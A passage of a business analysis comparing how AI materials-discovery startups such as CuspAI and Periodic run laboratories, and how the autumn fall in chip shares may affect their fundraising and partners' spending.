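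The two approaches are more similar than they sound, because CuspAI plans to spend much of its new money on laboratories with its partners. If it pays for machines that work mainly on its own projects, it will get much of the speed that comes from owning a laboratory without having to run one. It would still have less control over the data, though how much less depends on contracts that nobody outside has seen. For chip materials, working through partners looks better, since a material has to suit a customer's production line anyway. For powders and perhaps MOFs, where the equipment is cheaper and the software needs thousands of results, Periodic's approach looks stronger.

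### Raising money after the fall in share prices

Most of these companies raised their money before AI and chip shares fell in the autumn. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Investors in a startup's next round will look at what similar listed companies are worth. If CuspAI raised another $450 million at half its July valuation, it would have to sell about 26% of the company instead of 15%.

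CuspAI can probably wait, because its July round could pay for several years of work. The fall is more dangerous for a company that was still negotiating, as Lila was in June, or for one that must pay for laboratories even when it has no customers. CuspAI can cut spending faster than a company with laboratories to maintain, by sending its partners less work. But the partners can cut back too, and a chipmaker whose shares have dropped may decide that a material due in the late 2030s is among the easier projects to postpone.
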